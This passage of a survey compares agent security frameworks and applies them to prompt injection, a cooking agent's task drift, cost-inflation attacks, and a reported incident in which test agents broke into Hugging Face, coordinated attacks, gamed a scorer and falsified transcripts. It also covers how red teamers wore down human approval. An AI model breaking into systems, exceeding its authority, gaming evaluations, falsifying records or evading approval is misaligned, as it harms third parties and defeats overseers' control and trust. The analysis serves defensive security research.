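A data flow integrity policy would block the purchase if it kept the supplier's certificate number from filling a field in the order until trusted code had verified it, as Santos-Grueiro's gate could. But the protection would come from an extra rule about certificates, not from Qu and colleagues' own rules against leaks.

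The argument also omits problems that start with the agent itself. Qu and colleagues define security violations as departures from the user's intent "due to attacks", which excludes an agent that departs from that intent on its own. Instruction integrity wouldn't reliably catch this either, because an agent that goes to absurd lengths to finish a task is still acting on its user's instruction.

### Does a violation need an attacker?

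In an example from the March 2026 framework by Siu and colleagues, a user asks a cooking assistant to find a recipe and order the ingredients. The recipe recommends a particular brand of pan, and the assistant adds a skillet to the cart, though the web page contains no instruction to buy one. The assistant has widened its own task, which Siu and colleagues call task drift and count as a violation of task alignment.

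They treat a goal that the agent invents for itself as more serious. If the cooking assistant copies its weights to an outside server to avoid being shut down, it violates both task alignment and source authorization, because it has no authority to give itself orders. In their position paper, Siu and colleagues conclude the same about a coding agent and call the copying an "attack", although nobody attacks the agent. The framework's threat model describes only attackers, so the framework lists violations that its threat model doesn't cover.

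Agents set themselves smaller goals all the time, and most of these have to be allowed. In the position paper's example, an agent fixing a login bug may update a related security library but may not start speeding up unrelated database queries. The skillet is harder to classify because the dish needs a pan.

Baek and colleagues define goal integrity more narrowly, as pursuing the authorised objective "without adversarial redirection". They include deceptive or strategic misalignment only where an adversary induced it, somebody deliberately implanted it, or it is exploitable as a security failure. The skillet may fall within even this definition, because if recipe sites noticed that the assistant buys whatever pan a page recommends, they would have a reason to recommend expensive ones. Much unprovoked drift could count as exploitable in this way, so the definition may not be very narrow in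 practice.

Microsoft classifies failures by their results. A security failure causes a loss of the agentic system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A safety failure affects the responsible implementation of AI and often harms users or society, for example when a system gives some users worse service without being told to. Microsoft's example of a security failure involves a "threat actor" who alters what the system is trying to do, but the definition doesn't require one. Whether the skillet case belongs under security therefore depends on the disputed question of whether integrity covers behaviour that the agent changed by itself.

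Applied to four cases, the definitions give these results:

| What happens | Siu and colleagues | Baek and colleagues | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email gives the assistant a new goal | Violation | Violation | Security failure |
| A trigger that someone planted in training makes it abandon its task | Violation | Violation | Security failure |
| It buys a skillet unprompted | Violation | Only if the habit is exploitable | Depends on what integrity covers |
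| It gives some users worse service unprompted | Only if this departs from the authorised task | Only if the habit is exploitable | Safety failure |

Authority can separate security violations from ordinary mistakes just as well as requiring an attacker does. This addresses a good reason for that requirement, which is that every mistake might otherwise count as a violation. An assistant that adds up invoices wrongly is doing its authorised job badly, whereas one that buys a skillet is doing something nobody authorised. It also seems odd to make an attack part of a security property's definition, since an attack is only one way of breaking the property.

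### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a given program and retrieve a hidden "flag" as proof. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals to measure their full ability. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

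Agents got onto the internet and used exposed credentials and previously unknown software flaws to enter Hugging Face's production systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' conduct with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared service, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

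OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes dangerous actions "that no human directed" and names four patterns behind them: cheating to get a better score, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident.

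Accounts of the agents' motive differ. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had broken in to obtain test solutions. METR concluded five weeks later that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to reconstruct the flags, but they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag they had captured in an unintended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check transcripts, so the break-in couldn't have improved their scores.

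METR's account of the motive seems more reliable because it draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and more than 70,000 of their messages and files. But the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. They also didn't try to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report.

#### Under Siu and colleagues' properties

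Under Siu and colleagues' framework, the incident is clearly a violation, but which property failed depends on how one describes the task. If the task was to get a passing score, action alignment failed, because the agents kept their objective but the break-in went far beyond what it authorised. If the task was to exploit one particular program, task alignment failed, because attacking another company was a new objective. OpenAI's description favours the second account, at least for some agents. One of them noted in its reasoning that it had diverged from the original challenge into work for the "swarm".

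Source authorisation also failed. OpenAI describes an agent that held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. The message worked like an injected instruction, since it came from a source with no right to give it. The agents that first proposed the attack did not have that excuse. Others saw the activity on the board, judged it wrong and refused to join.

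#### Under Baek and colleagues' properties

No outsider redirected the agents, so they arguably kept their goal integrity as Baek and colleagues define it. The hesitant agent lost it only if a fellow agent counts as an adversary. But Baek and colleagues also list action and authorization integrity, which requires actions to comply with delegated authority and the applicable security policies. That definition doesn't mention an adversary, and the agents plainly violated its requirements.

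Baek and colleagues' entry on reward hacking, where an agent meets the measured criterion for success while defeating its purpose, leads to the same conclusion. They count reward hacking as relevant to security when someone or something can manipulate or exploit the evaluator's feedback, and the agents were trying to do that. Their taxonomy therefore includes the incident, even though their rule about misalignment might seem to exclude it.

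#### Under Microsoft's division

The incident fits both of Microsoft's categories, security and safety. OpenAI lost control of parts of its own research systems, which is a security failure. The agents also harmed Hugging Face, a company they had no connection with, through conduct nobody had asked for, which looks like a safety failure. OpenAI's technical report similarly draws separate lessons for security and for alignment. Microsoft's security category strictly covers losses to *the agentic system*, so it would include the damage at OpenAI but not at Hugging Face.

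### Whose integrity was broken?

The integrity of Hugging Face's systems was broken under any of the definitions, because its servers ran commands that nobody there had approved. Confidentiality failed too, because the agents took credentials and private data. For Hugging Face, the agents were attackers. A written instruction from OpenAI would have changed who was to blame, but Hugging Face's systems would still have been violated, because OpenAI had no right to order a break-in.

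The agents also broke the integrity of OpenAI's research infrastructure, where they gained administrator access to a cluster of computers. The intruders were programs that OpenAI itself was running, but computer security has long dealt with insiders who misuse legitimate access, so this case doesn't need a new definition either.

Agents also falsified some of the records OpenAI would have used to measure what its models could do. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, by making it appear that they had run a different command from the real one. All the falsification METR saw was on a small scale.

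It is harder to say whether anyone broke the integrity of the agents themselves. Nobody tampered with their weights or planted a goal. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. In a later evaluation, it found that adding ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions could make attempts to compromise infrastructure over 100 times rarer. In this sense, the agents were working as OpenAI had built and configured them. Their integrity was intact if the term means that nobody has altered the agent without permission, but they had lost it before they reached Hugging Face if it means that the agent's behaviour stays within what somebody with authority has allowed.

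The second definition is more useful to anyone responding to an incident, because it doesn't depend on finding the cause. Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and disclosed it by 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own tests until 20 July.

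## Availability, authenticity, accountability and oversight

People need good records to trace an intrusion to the agents behind it, and someone must have the power to stop those agents to end it. Some taxonomies treat accountability and oversight as separate security properties, along with availability and authenticity, while others omit most of the four. We can test whether one of these properties is independent by looking for a case where it fails while confidentiality and integrity both hold.

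### Availability

Availability can fail even when confidentiality and integrity hold. If an attacker floods the mail server with traffic, the office assistant can't read the morning's mail, although no secret has leaked and nobody has changed anything. Yet the framework of Siu and colleagues has no availability property. Its conditions apply to each action an agent takes, so an agent that never acted would satisfy them all. The framework of Qu and colleagues also lacks an availability property, since its four properties all concern integrity.

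This omission affects testing. The position paper *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu et al., 2026) keeps the same four properties and argues that the definition of agent security determines which violations existing evaluations can detect. By that reasoning, a benchmark limited to the four properties could miss an attack that only wastes time and money.

Agents are vulnerable to such attacks because their loop has no fixed length. The model can keep calling tools until it writes a final answer, and every step costs money. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) describes how a malicious agent can exploit honest ones. In a livelock, it repeatedly gives another agent a task with instructions to send the result back, which keeps the agents busy indefinitely without finishing anything. It can also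 pad a task with text that every later agent has to read, or pass each task to the least capable agent available. A sophisticated attacker leaves the extra work to the honest agents and keeps the final answer correct, so integrity checks don't detect the attack.

A "denial of wallet" attack runs up the victim's bill. Researchers used the term in 2021 for cloud services that charge by use, and *Persistent Billable State* (2026) applies it to agents that call tools. The paper cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets. Such overruns can also happen without an attacker.

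*Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) measured one such attack, in which the attacker controls a tool server and a search program rewrites the server's harmless text into versions that draw the agent into a long exchange. For example, the tool may require a long sequence of numbers for "calibration". The agent still completes the task correctly, but the attack multiplied the cost of a query by up to 658 and produced more than 60,000 tokens. At the highest rate, a $100 budget meant for 10,000 one-cent queries would cover only 15.

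The figure of 658 is a maximum, measured in an emulator with canned tool responses and tasks that needed only one tool. The attack also requires control of a tool the agent uses, which *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes as a much stronger capability than planting text for the agent to read.

This is arguably an integrity attack, because the tool steered the agent into useless calls. *OTora* (2026) tries to separate availability attacks from integrity attacks by counting an attack as successful only if it greatly increases cost or delay without changing the task's outcome or violating a safety policy. But nobody authorised the extra steps, so they could still violate integrity under the wide definition.

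*OverServe* (2026) presents a harder case for that objection. Its example is a status tool that accurately reports on a background process, which runs no faster when the agent checks more often. In each of two runs, the agent made 42 calls, 38 of them to check the status. This was 8.4 times the normal number, which is about five. The tool worked as described, and no single check was clearly unreasonable, so a rule that judges actions one at a time can't detect that the total was excessive.

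Defences can also reduce availability. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), an attacker subtly alters harmless images so that a guard model, which screens requests for policy violations, mistakes them for dangerous ones. When a user includes such an image in an ordinary request, the guard blocks the request. Frustrated users may then switch the guard off, just as the spammer in the SpamBayes attack hoped users would switch off their spam filter. An attacker can also overload a guard, forcing the system to either wait for it or proceed without its protection.

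*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026), a survey of 206 works, recommends limits on time, on how deeply an agent can nest its plans, and on the rate of calls. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) keeps the budget and the record of spending outside the agent, where an attacker who controls documents and tool results can't change them. This caps spending but may not keep the service available. If the attacker uses up the budget, the assistant stops and the employee still doesn't get her summary.

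### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists distinguish two kinds of requirement on a program's behaviour over time. A *safety* property requires that something bad never happens, such as a payment without approval. A *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens, such as a reply to every request. A breach of a safety property, in this technical sense, can be harmless.

A safety violation occurs at a definite moment, so a monitor can detect it and often prevent it by blocking the action. No finite log can prove a liveness violation, such as an agent never replying, because the reply might still come. Blocking actions can't make the agent reply, and a program that does nothing usually satisfies every safety property. Noninterference is neither a safety nor a liveness property, because showing a violation requires comparing two runs.

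*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) applies the distinction between safety and liveness properties to systems with several agents. In its model, a host agent receives the user's request, splits it into sub-tasks, assigns these to other agents or tools, and combines the results. Each sub-task moves through states such as "ready", "in progress", "failed" and "completed". The paper defines 30 properties, 16 for the host agent and 14 for sub-tasks. Twelve are liveness properties, ten are safety properties, and the rest cover, for example, whether outside calls get a response and which states a failed sub-task may enter next.

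They write the properties in temporal logic, where AG means "at every point in every possible future" and AF means "eventually, in every possible future". Their first liveness property is that every user request eventually gets a response:

AG(request → AF response).

One of their safety properties is that the host agent invokes an outside agent or tool only if that agent or tool has passed validation:

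AG(invoke(*e*) → validated(*e*)).

The liveness property rules out a permanent livelock, but it sets no deadline. A system under the 658-fold attack still satisfies it because the answer eventually arrives. A stricter rule would require every request to be answered within ten minutes. This is a safety property, since a violation occurs at a definite moment, and it is closer to what users mean by availability.

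The safety property depends on the validation, which Allegrini and colleagues assume works correctly. The property also covers only the recipient of a call. If the supplier's email led the host agent to plan a transfer of the payroll file, a validated mail tool could send the file without violating the property. None of the 30 properties specifies who must authorise an action or where data may go.

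Some of the properties also conflict when a sub-task fails. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to email the payroll total to the finance director, and the first sub-task, reading the file, fails permanently. One safety property forbids sending the email, because the email depends on a sub-task that never completed. But a liveness property requires every planned sub-task to start eventually. Another safety property forbids any response to the user until all sub-tasks have started, so the assistant couldn't report the error. The formulas therefore need exceptions for failed and cancelled work. Allegrini and colleagues leave checking the formulas against real code to future work.

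### Authenticity and delegation

U.S. law counts authenticity as part of integrity, and most attacks on authenticity steer a system's behaviour without authority. A separate term is still useful because a forged message can arrive exactly as the forger wrote it, so checking for alterations won't detect the forgery.

*Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of several agents that respond to security incidents. One investigates alerts, another proposes repairs, and an oversight agent enforces approvals. An attacker who impersonates the oversight agent can approve his own changes.

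An agent can prove its identity with a private key. Another party sends it a fresh random number, the agent signs the number, and the other party checks the signature against a public key registered to that agent. Mostafavi proposes linking each agent's key to a decentralized identifier, a standard form of digital identity. The check shows that whoever replied has the key. Like the signature on an add-on, it doesn't show that the agent is behaving properly.

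An agent needs to prove on whose behalf it acts as well as its own identity. If an AI assistant logs in with an employee's password, a payroll server can't tell which of them made a request. It is better for the employee to sign a statement that names the assistant, lists the actions it may take and sets an expiry date. The assistant then presents the statement along with proof of its own identity.

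Much of this information can disappear when agents delegate. Suppose the office assistant passes a request to a payroll agent, which passes part of it to a database agent. If each agent signs only its own message, the database agent can verify that the payroll agent is genuine, but not who the employee is or what she is allowed to see. Allegrini and colleagues describe how a malicious agent without access to a sensitive tool could exploit this by giving an innocent-sounding task to an agent that has access. This is the confused deputy problem again, and it can occur even when every agent in the chain has proved its identity.

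The agents could instead pass along the employee's signed statement, and each agent could narrow the permission it grants but not widen it. This would preserve her identity and the limits of her permission, but not necessarily the purpose of her request. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* includes an attack in which a malicious agent edits the original task to make itself the coordinator, so that all work passes through it. A signature on the original text would expose the edit. But honest agents also rewrite tasks when they divide them up, and a signature can't show whether a query to the salary table serves the original request, so a person or another system still has to judge that.

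### Accountability

Accountability requires that people can establish afterwards what an agent did and who was responsible. A log of tool calls isn't enough, because the assistant's authorised and unauthorised payroll emails can be identical. Abuadbba and colleagues want investigators to be able to reconstruct who authorised an action, which policies applied and which tool calls ran. Mostafavi also wants each action linked to the reasoning, memories and observations that preceded it. For the payroll email, a useful log would answer these questions:

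| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| What happened? | The exact call, including the recipient, attachment, time and result |
| Who acted? | The agent, its version and any agents that passed on the task |
| Who authorised it? | The employee's identity, her request and the limits of each delegation |
| What came before it? | The emails, memory notes, tool results and reasoning in the context |
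| Who approved it? | The approver, and what the screen showed her |
| Which rules applied? | The version of the policy and the result of the check |

Mostafavi expects such a record to let people reconstruct the agent's "precise cognitive state". That seems too optimistic, since Mostafavi also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its action. The log can show that the supplier's email was in the context, but not necessarily that it caused the transfer.

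To protect the log, Mostafavi suggests that agents sign every action and that the system store the records in a Merkle tree, which combines the digital fingerprints of all the entries into a single fingerprint. Anyone who kept an earlier copy of that fingerprint can detect later changes to the entries it covers. The method can't detect an entry that was false from the start. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified their own transcripts, so software outside the agent should write the log.

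Accountability can fail while confidentiality and integrity hold. If the assistant properly sends the payroll file to the contractor but keeps no record of the employee's order, neither property is violated, but the employee could later deny giving that order. The statutory definition of integrity includes nonrepudiation, which covers part of this problem, but it doesn't require a log of everything an investigator might need. Such a log also creates a confidentiality problem. Abuadbba and colleagues recommend logging prompts, tool calls and data access by default, which could put the company's salaries in a second file that needs protection.

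### The power to stop an agent

Abuadbba and colleagues include approval gates, stop rules and controls on who may override an agent in their security framework. Baek and colleagues also say that agent security depends partly on human oversight. Oversight is needed mainly because other protections can fail, and an agent can do a great deal of damage before anyone works out why they failed. An attacker who has hijacked the agent may also try to block a stop order or forge an approval. The power to stop an agent is therefore a security requirement, because it has to work against an adversary.

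An instruction to stop is weaker than a control that enforces it, such as revoking an agent's access to a database, because the instruction works only if the model obeys. Abuadbba and colleagues cite reports that a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database in July 2025 during a "code freeze", when nobody was supposed to make changes.

Mostafavi writes the rule for irreversible actions, such as deleting files for good or sending money, as

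execute(*a*) ⟺ a human authorised *a*.

The arrow in the formula should point only from left to right. The two-way arrow also requires the agent to carry out every approved action, so a person who changed her mind could not stop it. The formula also omits a verifiable way to undo the action, which the accompanying text allows as an alternative to approval.

Allegrini and colleagues add that a cancelled sub-task must stay cancelled. This rule prevents the host agent from restarting the work, but it doesn't ensure that an outside agent stops when the host marks the task as cancelled, and it can't recall an email already sent.

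Oversight seems to follow from the classical properties if they also apply to the channel between the person and the agent. Suppose the employee orders 200 payment reminders, notices after the tenth email that the amount is wrong, and presses "stop". If the assistant receives the order and ignores it, the remaining emails are unauthorized, which violates integrity in the wide sense. If the order never reaches the assistant, the stop function is unavailable. A designer who protects only the agent's ordinary work could easily overlook both failures.

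The control also needs protection, since anyone who can forge a stop order can shut the agent down. Genuine approvers can fail too. Abuadbba and colleagues mention fatigue, over-reliance on agents and people who bypass the policy.

### When security absorbs trustworthiness

Mostafavi's taxonomy has six dimensions of trustworthiness: security, safety and robustness, privacy, explainability and verifiability, fairness, and accountability. Abuadbba and colleagues' 4C framework divides security into four layers, which they compare to parts of human society. Core covers the agent's software, memory, tools and permissions. Connection covers communication and trust between agents. Cognition covers beliefs, goals and plans, and Compliance covers law, ethics and organisational rules. The two schemes put the same requirements in different places:

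| Requirement | Mostafavi | Abuadbba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Security | No category, though dropped tasks appear under Connection |
| Authenticity | Mainly accountability, through signed actions | Connection |
| Accountability | A separate dimension | Mainly Compliance |
| Oversight | Safety, through approval of irreversible actions | Connection, Cognition and Compliance |
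| Fair treatment of users | A separate dimension | Compliance, as part of ethics |

Papers use the term "fairness" differently. In Mostafavi's taxonomy, fairness concerns equal treatment of people and the allocation of resources, while safety concerns harm without malicious intent. Allegrini and colleagues use fairness to mean that every call to an outside agent or tool eventually ends.

The broader lists cover failures that a narrow definition would miss. Abuadbba and colleagues point out that an agent can cause harm using only authorised tools if its beliefs or goals have drifted. A company that reviewed only its defences against outsiders would overlook this risk. Abuadbba and colleagues want security to move from protecting assets to protecting "behavioral integrity", meaning that behaviour stays aligned with intent over time. One of their examples is Google's Gemini CLI, a coding assistant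 that reportedly destroyed a user's files in July 2025 after misinterpreting a failed command.

Mostafavi's list also makes conflicts between goals easier to see. Extra security checks slow an agent down, noise added to protect private memories makes the agent worse at finding the right memory, and strict safety filters block harmless commands. A team that measured only successful attacks would not notice these drawbacks.

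A wider definition of security is harder to test. A company can check whether salary data reached anyone outside a list of permitted recipients, but it is much less clear how to check whether an agent's behaviour matches human values. Abuadbba and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is conceptual and still needs metrics and benchmarks.

Broad categories can also obscure what went wrong. Abuadbba and colleagues use EchoLeak as an example of a Compliance failure, because the system didn't enforce the company's written policy. That fairly describes the cause, but it doesn't identify the loss, which was of confidentiality. Mostafavi's taxonomy puts a leak from one user's session into another's under privacy, although the leak also breaches confidentiality, which is part of security. A privacy team and a security team could each assume that the other was responsible for it.

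Fairness is the clearest example of a desirable property that should not be counted as part of security. Mostafavi's fairness condition requires that two groups of users get the same average benefit from the agent. An agent can violate this condition without an attacker and without exceeding anyone's authority, and it can satisfy it by serving both groups equally badly. The remedy for unfairness is usually better data or a different objective, neither of which a security team normally controls. It therefore seems better to treat security as one part of trustworthiness, as Mostafavi does, than to call the whole list of properties security. If an attacker deliberately made the agent give one group worse service, that would still count as a breach of integrity.

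## Frameworks from standards bodies and companies

The frameworks that companies and standards bodies publish for agent security mostly list risks, attack techniques, failures, principles or controls, so security teams that deploy agents rarely start from a list of security properties. A company can work through one of these frameworks without deciding which properties its agent must maintain. STRIDE, an older method from Microsoft, avoids this problem because it derives each type of threat from a property.

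### STRIDE

Microsoft engineers Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE in 1999. The letters stand for six threats, each of which violates one security property. To use STRIDE, an analyst diagrams a system's programs, data stores, data flows and outside parties. She marks the trust boundaries, where data passes between parts with different levels of trust, and asks which of the six threats could occur at each point.

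An agent needs this analysis twice, because an attacker can target the agent itself and can also use it against the systems that its tools reach. For the office assistant, the results might look like this:

| Threat | Property violated | The assistant as target | The assistant as user of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | Someone poses as the employee and gives orders | It logs in as the employee, so a server can't tell them apart |
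| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters a note in its memory | It changes a supplier's account number in the company's records |
| Repudiation | Nonrepudiation | The employee denies having ordered a transfer | The mail log names the employee as author of a message the model wrote |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A user extracts its system prompt | It emails the payroll file to an outsider |
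| Denial of service | Availability | A tool draws it into a pointless long exchange | It floods the mail server with searches |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An email's author gets to give it orders | It uses the employee's permissions for someone who has none |

The supplier's email with the hidden instruction belongs in both of the last two columns, because the supplier gains the power to give orders and the assistant then discloses the salaries. An analyst who examined only the mail tool would find neither threat, since the call looks legitimate. She would need a trust boundary between the employee's request and the supplier's email, but she couldn't draw one on a diagram that shows the assistant as a single program, because both are in the same context.

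*Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, from the industry association Cloud Security Alliance, describes a scanner that used a variant of STRIDE to look for threats in software. On agent code, the scanner would flag a database query as open to injected commands. But it did not detect that the query's details came from a model's tool call, which came from user input that had crossed three trust boundaries without any checks.

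The developers improved the scanner by adding categories from MAESTRO, the Cloud Security Alliance's method for examining an agent layer by layer. The alliance's *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework MAESTRO* argues that STRIDE and five other established methods fall short for agents. The scanner is weak evidence for that, since an analyst who had drawn all three boundaries could have found the path with ordinary STRIDE. The difficulty seems to lie more in drawing the diagram than in STRIDE's six threat categories.

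STRIDE has a clearer gap when there is no attacker. When the cooking assistant buys a skillet unprompted, no one has spoofed, tampered with or disclosed anything. An analyst could call the purchase elevation of privilege, but only by treating the assistant as the intruder. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) does include agents in that role. Its research agenda covers protecting the agent from outsiders, protecting the assets and goals that a user entrusts to it, and protecting everyone else from malicious agents. But the third part concerns agents built to attack, so it doesn't cover the skillet purchase either.

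### Microsoft's failure modes

Microsoft's taxonomy of April 2025 classifies *failure modes*, the ways an agent system can go wrong. It separates security failures from safety failures and marks each as novel or existing. Novel failures, such as a breakdown in communication between two agents, occur only in agents. Existing ones, such as bias and hallucination, also occur in other AI systems but matter more when the system can act. The definition of a security failure mentions confidentiality, integrity and availability, but the taxonomy doesn't sort failures by these properties.

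The first version drew on interviews, Microsoft's own testing and discussion across the company. By June 2026, Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, had spent another year testing deployed agents. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* adds seven modes:

- **Supply chain compromise.** A third-party plugin, tool or prompt template carries written instructions that change the agent's behaviour, without any malicious code.
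- **Goal hijacking.** Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal.
- **Trust escalation between agents.** A compromised agent claims a false identity or inflated permissions, and a coordinating agent doesn't check.
- **Visual attacks.** An agent that operates a screen reads text or images that a person wouldn't notice.
- **Session contamination.** Material planted early in a session biases later steps, although no single step looks wrong.
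- **Plugin abuse.** An attacker exploits the way agents connect to tools, for instance by running a malicious server that overrides a trusted one.
- **Capability disclosure.** The agent reveals its tools, its standing instructions or the rule for when it asks for approval.

These categories mix attack methods with attack outcomes. A visual attack is a method, while goal hijacking is an outcome that an attacker could achieve through a visual attack. Categories can also overlap, since a plugin with a poisoned description could count as either supply chain compromise or plugin abuse. Only capability disclosure is defined by the loss of a property, confidentiality. Microsoft added it because attackers can use an agent's leaked system prompt to learn which tools to target, whereas a chatbot's leaked prompt mostly embarrasses its owner. In many of the red team's most damaging attacks, the testers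 first had to extract such details, which they could often do just by asking.

Getting past human approval was the failure that testers exploited most consistently, and it was already in the first version. They wore people down with repeated requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to review. When the model decided whether to ask for approval, they also influenced that decision. Microsoft recommends using fixed rules to determine when to ask, and having software write the approval prompt from the actual tool calls instead of the agent's description of them. The post describes how often attacks succeeded with phrases such as "very high frequency" and gives no rates, so it is better evidence of which attacks work than of how likely they are to succeed.

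### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP, a non-profit organisation best known for its list of web application risks, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025. It is the 2026 edition, and OWASP's *Resources Library* lists no later one for agents. OWASP (2025) describes the entries as the "most critical security risks" facing these systems. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, link most of the entries to real incidents, and Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, explains each with an example:

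| Risk | Example | What the entry describes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | A hidden instruction in an email thread makes an assistant send out earlier messages and attachments | A changed goal |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | An agent asked to "clean old items" deletes valid records | A harmful action |
| Identity and privilege abuse | A powerful GitHub credential reaches a lesser agent, which makes a private repository public | Excess authority |
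| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool's output suggests further steps, and the agent takes them | A way in |
| Unexpected code execution | Auto-GPT runs a script from a web page, and the script escapes its container | A harmful action |
| Memory and context poisoning | Planted text in Gemini's memory affects answers weeks later | A way in |
| Insecure communication between agents | An attacker registers a fake agent, and the others accept it | A missing control |
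| Cascading failures | One false alert makes a chain of defence agents shut down a network | The spread of a failure |
| Human–agent trust exploitation | An assistant wrongly reports that a payment passed its checks, and a person approves it | A deceived person |
| Rogue agents | A coding agent deletes a production database and hides it | An agent out of control |

No entry is named after a security property, but the examples cover confidentiality, integrity and availability. The shutdown, for instance, is a loss of availability. The entries also overlap. In the supplier payment example, Sotiropoulos traces the assistant's false report to a poisoned memory, so the fraud fits both "memory poisoning" and "trust exploitation". This overlap needn't be a problem for a team that uses the list to prompt discussion, but it would distort a count of incidents by category.

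OWASP had already published a longer list of agent threats. According to *Agent Security*, a review of that list, it includes two of the six STRIDE threats under nearly their original names, "Identity Spoofing & Impersonation" and "Repudiation & Untraceability". OWASP's advice for agents also extends the old principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access it needs. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that OWASP now recommends "least agency", which limits the agent's autonomy as well.

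### Techniques, with and without an attacker

MITRE ATLAS catalogues the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, grouped by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage, from reconnaissance onward. It grew out of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft compiled in 2020 with MITRE and 11 other organisations. One stage, "Exfiltration", covers taking data out of a system, which is a loss of confidentiality. Another, "Impact", covers techniques that disrupt availability or compromise integrity. Investigators can use these stages to reconstruct an attack step by step. But every entry assumes an attacker, so ATLAS has no natural place for an agent that exceeds its task on its own.

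Cisco ran into the same limit in its own framework, which has three levels: objectives, techniques and subtechniques. In Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, which introduces the 2026 revision, a new objective called Agentic Autonomy Failures covers agents that go wrong without an identifiable outside instruction. It has three techniques:

- *Excessive agency* means acting beyond the authority given, for example by skipping a required approval.
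- *Goal drift* means adding unauthorised work or pursuing a different goal.
- *Reward hacking* means producing the appearance of success, for example by gaming a metric.

Cisco classifies the Hugging Face break-in as reward hacking and excessive agency. It also classifies Replit's database deletion as excessive agency, whereas Sotiropoulos classifies it under rogue agents. OWASP's rogue agents category covers both agents that an attacker has compromised and agents that drift from their intended behaviour. Cisco separates these cases because they call for different defences. This seems right, because filtering incoming text would not have stopped an agent that nobody had misled.

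The distinction between hijacking and drift depends on the available evidence, however. Cisco counts a change of goal as hijacking if a user, attacker, tool response or poisoned document introduced it, and as drift if there is no identifiable external instruction. If the assistant's log omitted the supplier's email, an investigator would classify a hijacking as drift and might retrain the model instead of isolating its inputs. Messages between agents are also hard to classify. The "GO" message in the Hugging Face incident came from outside the agent that obeyed it, but from inside the group.

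The revision also merges prompt injection and jailbreaking, which Cisco had treated as separate objectives. Cisco found that researchers would disagree about how to label the hardest cases, which made the labels less reliable for training detectors. The merger makes sense for a detector that sees only text, since the same wording can serve either purpose, but less sense for deciding what went wrong, because a user who talks a model out of its restrictions has some authority over the agent, while someone who writes a web page has none. Cisco still distinguishes inputs by source at the lower levels.

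To make the labels consistent, Cisco writes a detailed specification for each category, which a language model then applies to the agent's whole sequence of actions. One rule separates harm from violation. If an agent deletes a database without authorisation and someone verifies that a backup has restored it completely, the incident may lose its label for a bad outcome, but the record of an unauthorised action remains.

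### Principles for designers

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards organisation OASIS, offers design principles instead of a list of dangers. CoSAI (2025) wants agents to be:

1. governed by people, with clear accountability;
2. bounded and resilient;
3. transparent and verifiable.

Under the first principle, people set limits in advance and step in for risky or unusual actions. They do not have to approve every action, which CoSAI expects would lead to fatigue and "security theater". Under the second, designers choose beforehand how an agent should fail, for example by stopping or by falling back to a few predictable functions. A news summariser might fall back, while an agent making payments should probably stop.

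The principles mention confidentiality controls and the integrity of models. CoSAI's summary of them doesn't name availability, though resilience implies it. CoSAI also gives integrity an unusual meaning for agents, requiring all components and actions to be observable and their behaviour and provenance to be verifiable. This is closer to accountability. If an assistant sends the payroll file to the supplier and keeps a perfect log, its behaviour is observable and verifiable. The log helps the company find out what happened, but the assistant has still broken integrity in the sense of acting without authority.

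*Securing Agentic AI*, a 2025 discussion paper from Singapore and the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, describes the aim of agent security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the underlying systems. It then groups what is new about agents under three other headings: more places to attack, rogue actions and disclosure of sensitive data. Disclosure corresponds to confidentiality, but availability has no heading of its own. Rogue actions correspond roughly to integrity in the wide sense, because they include the actions of misaligned agents.

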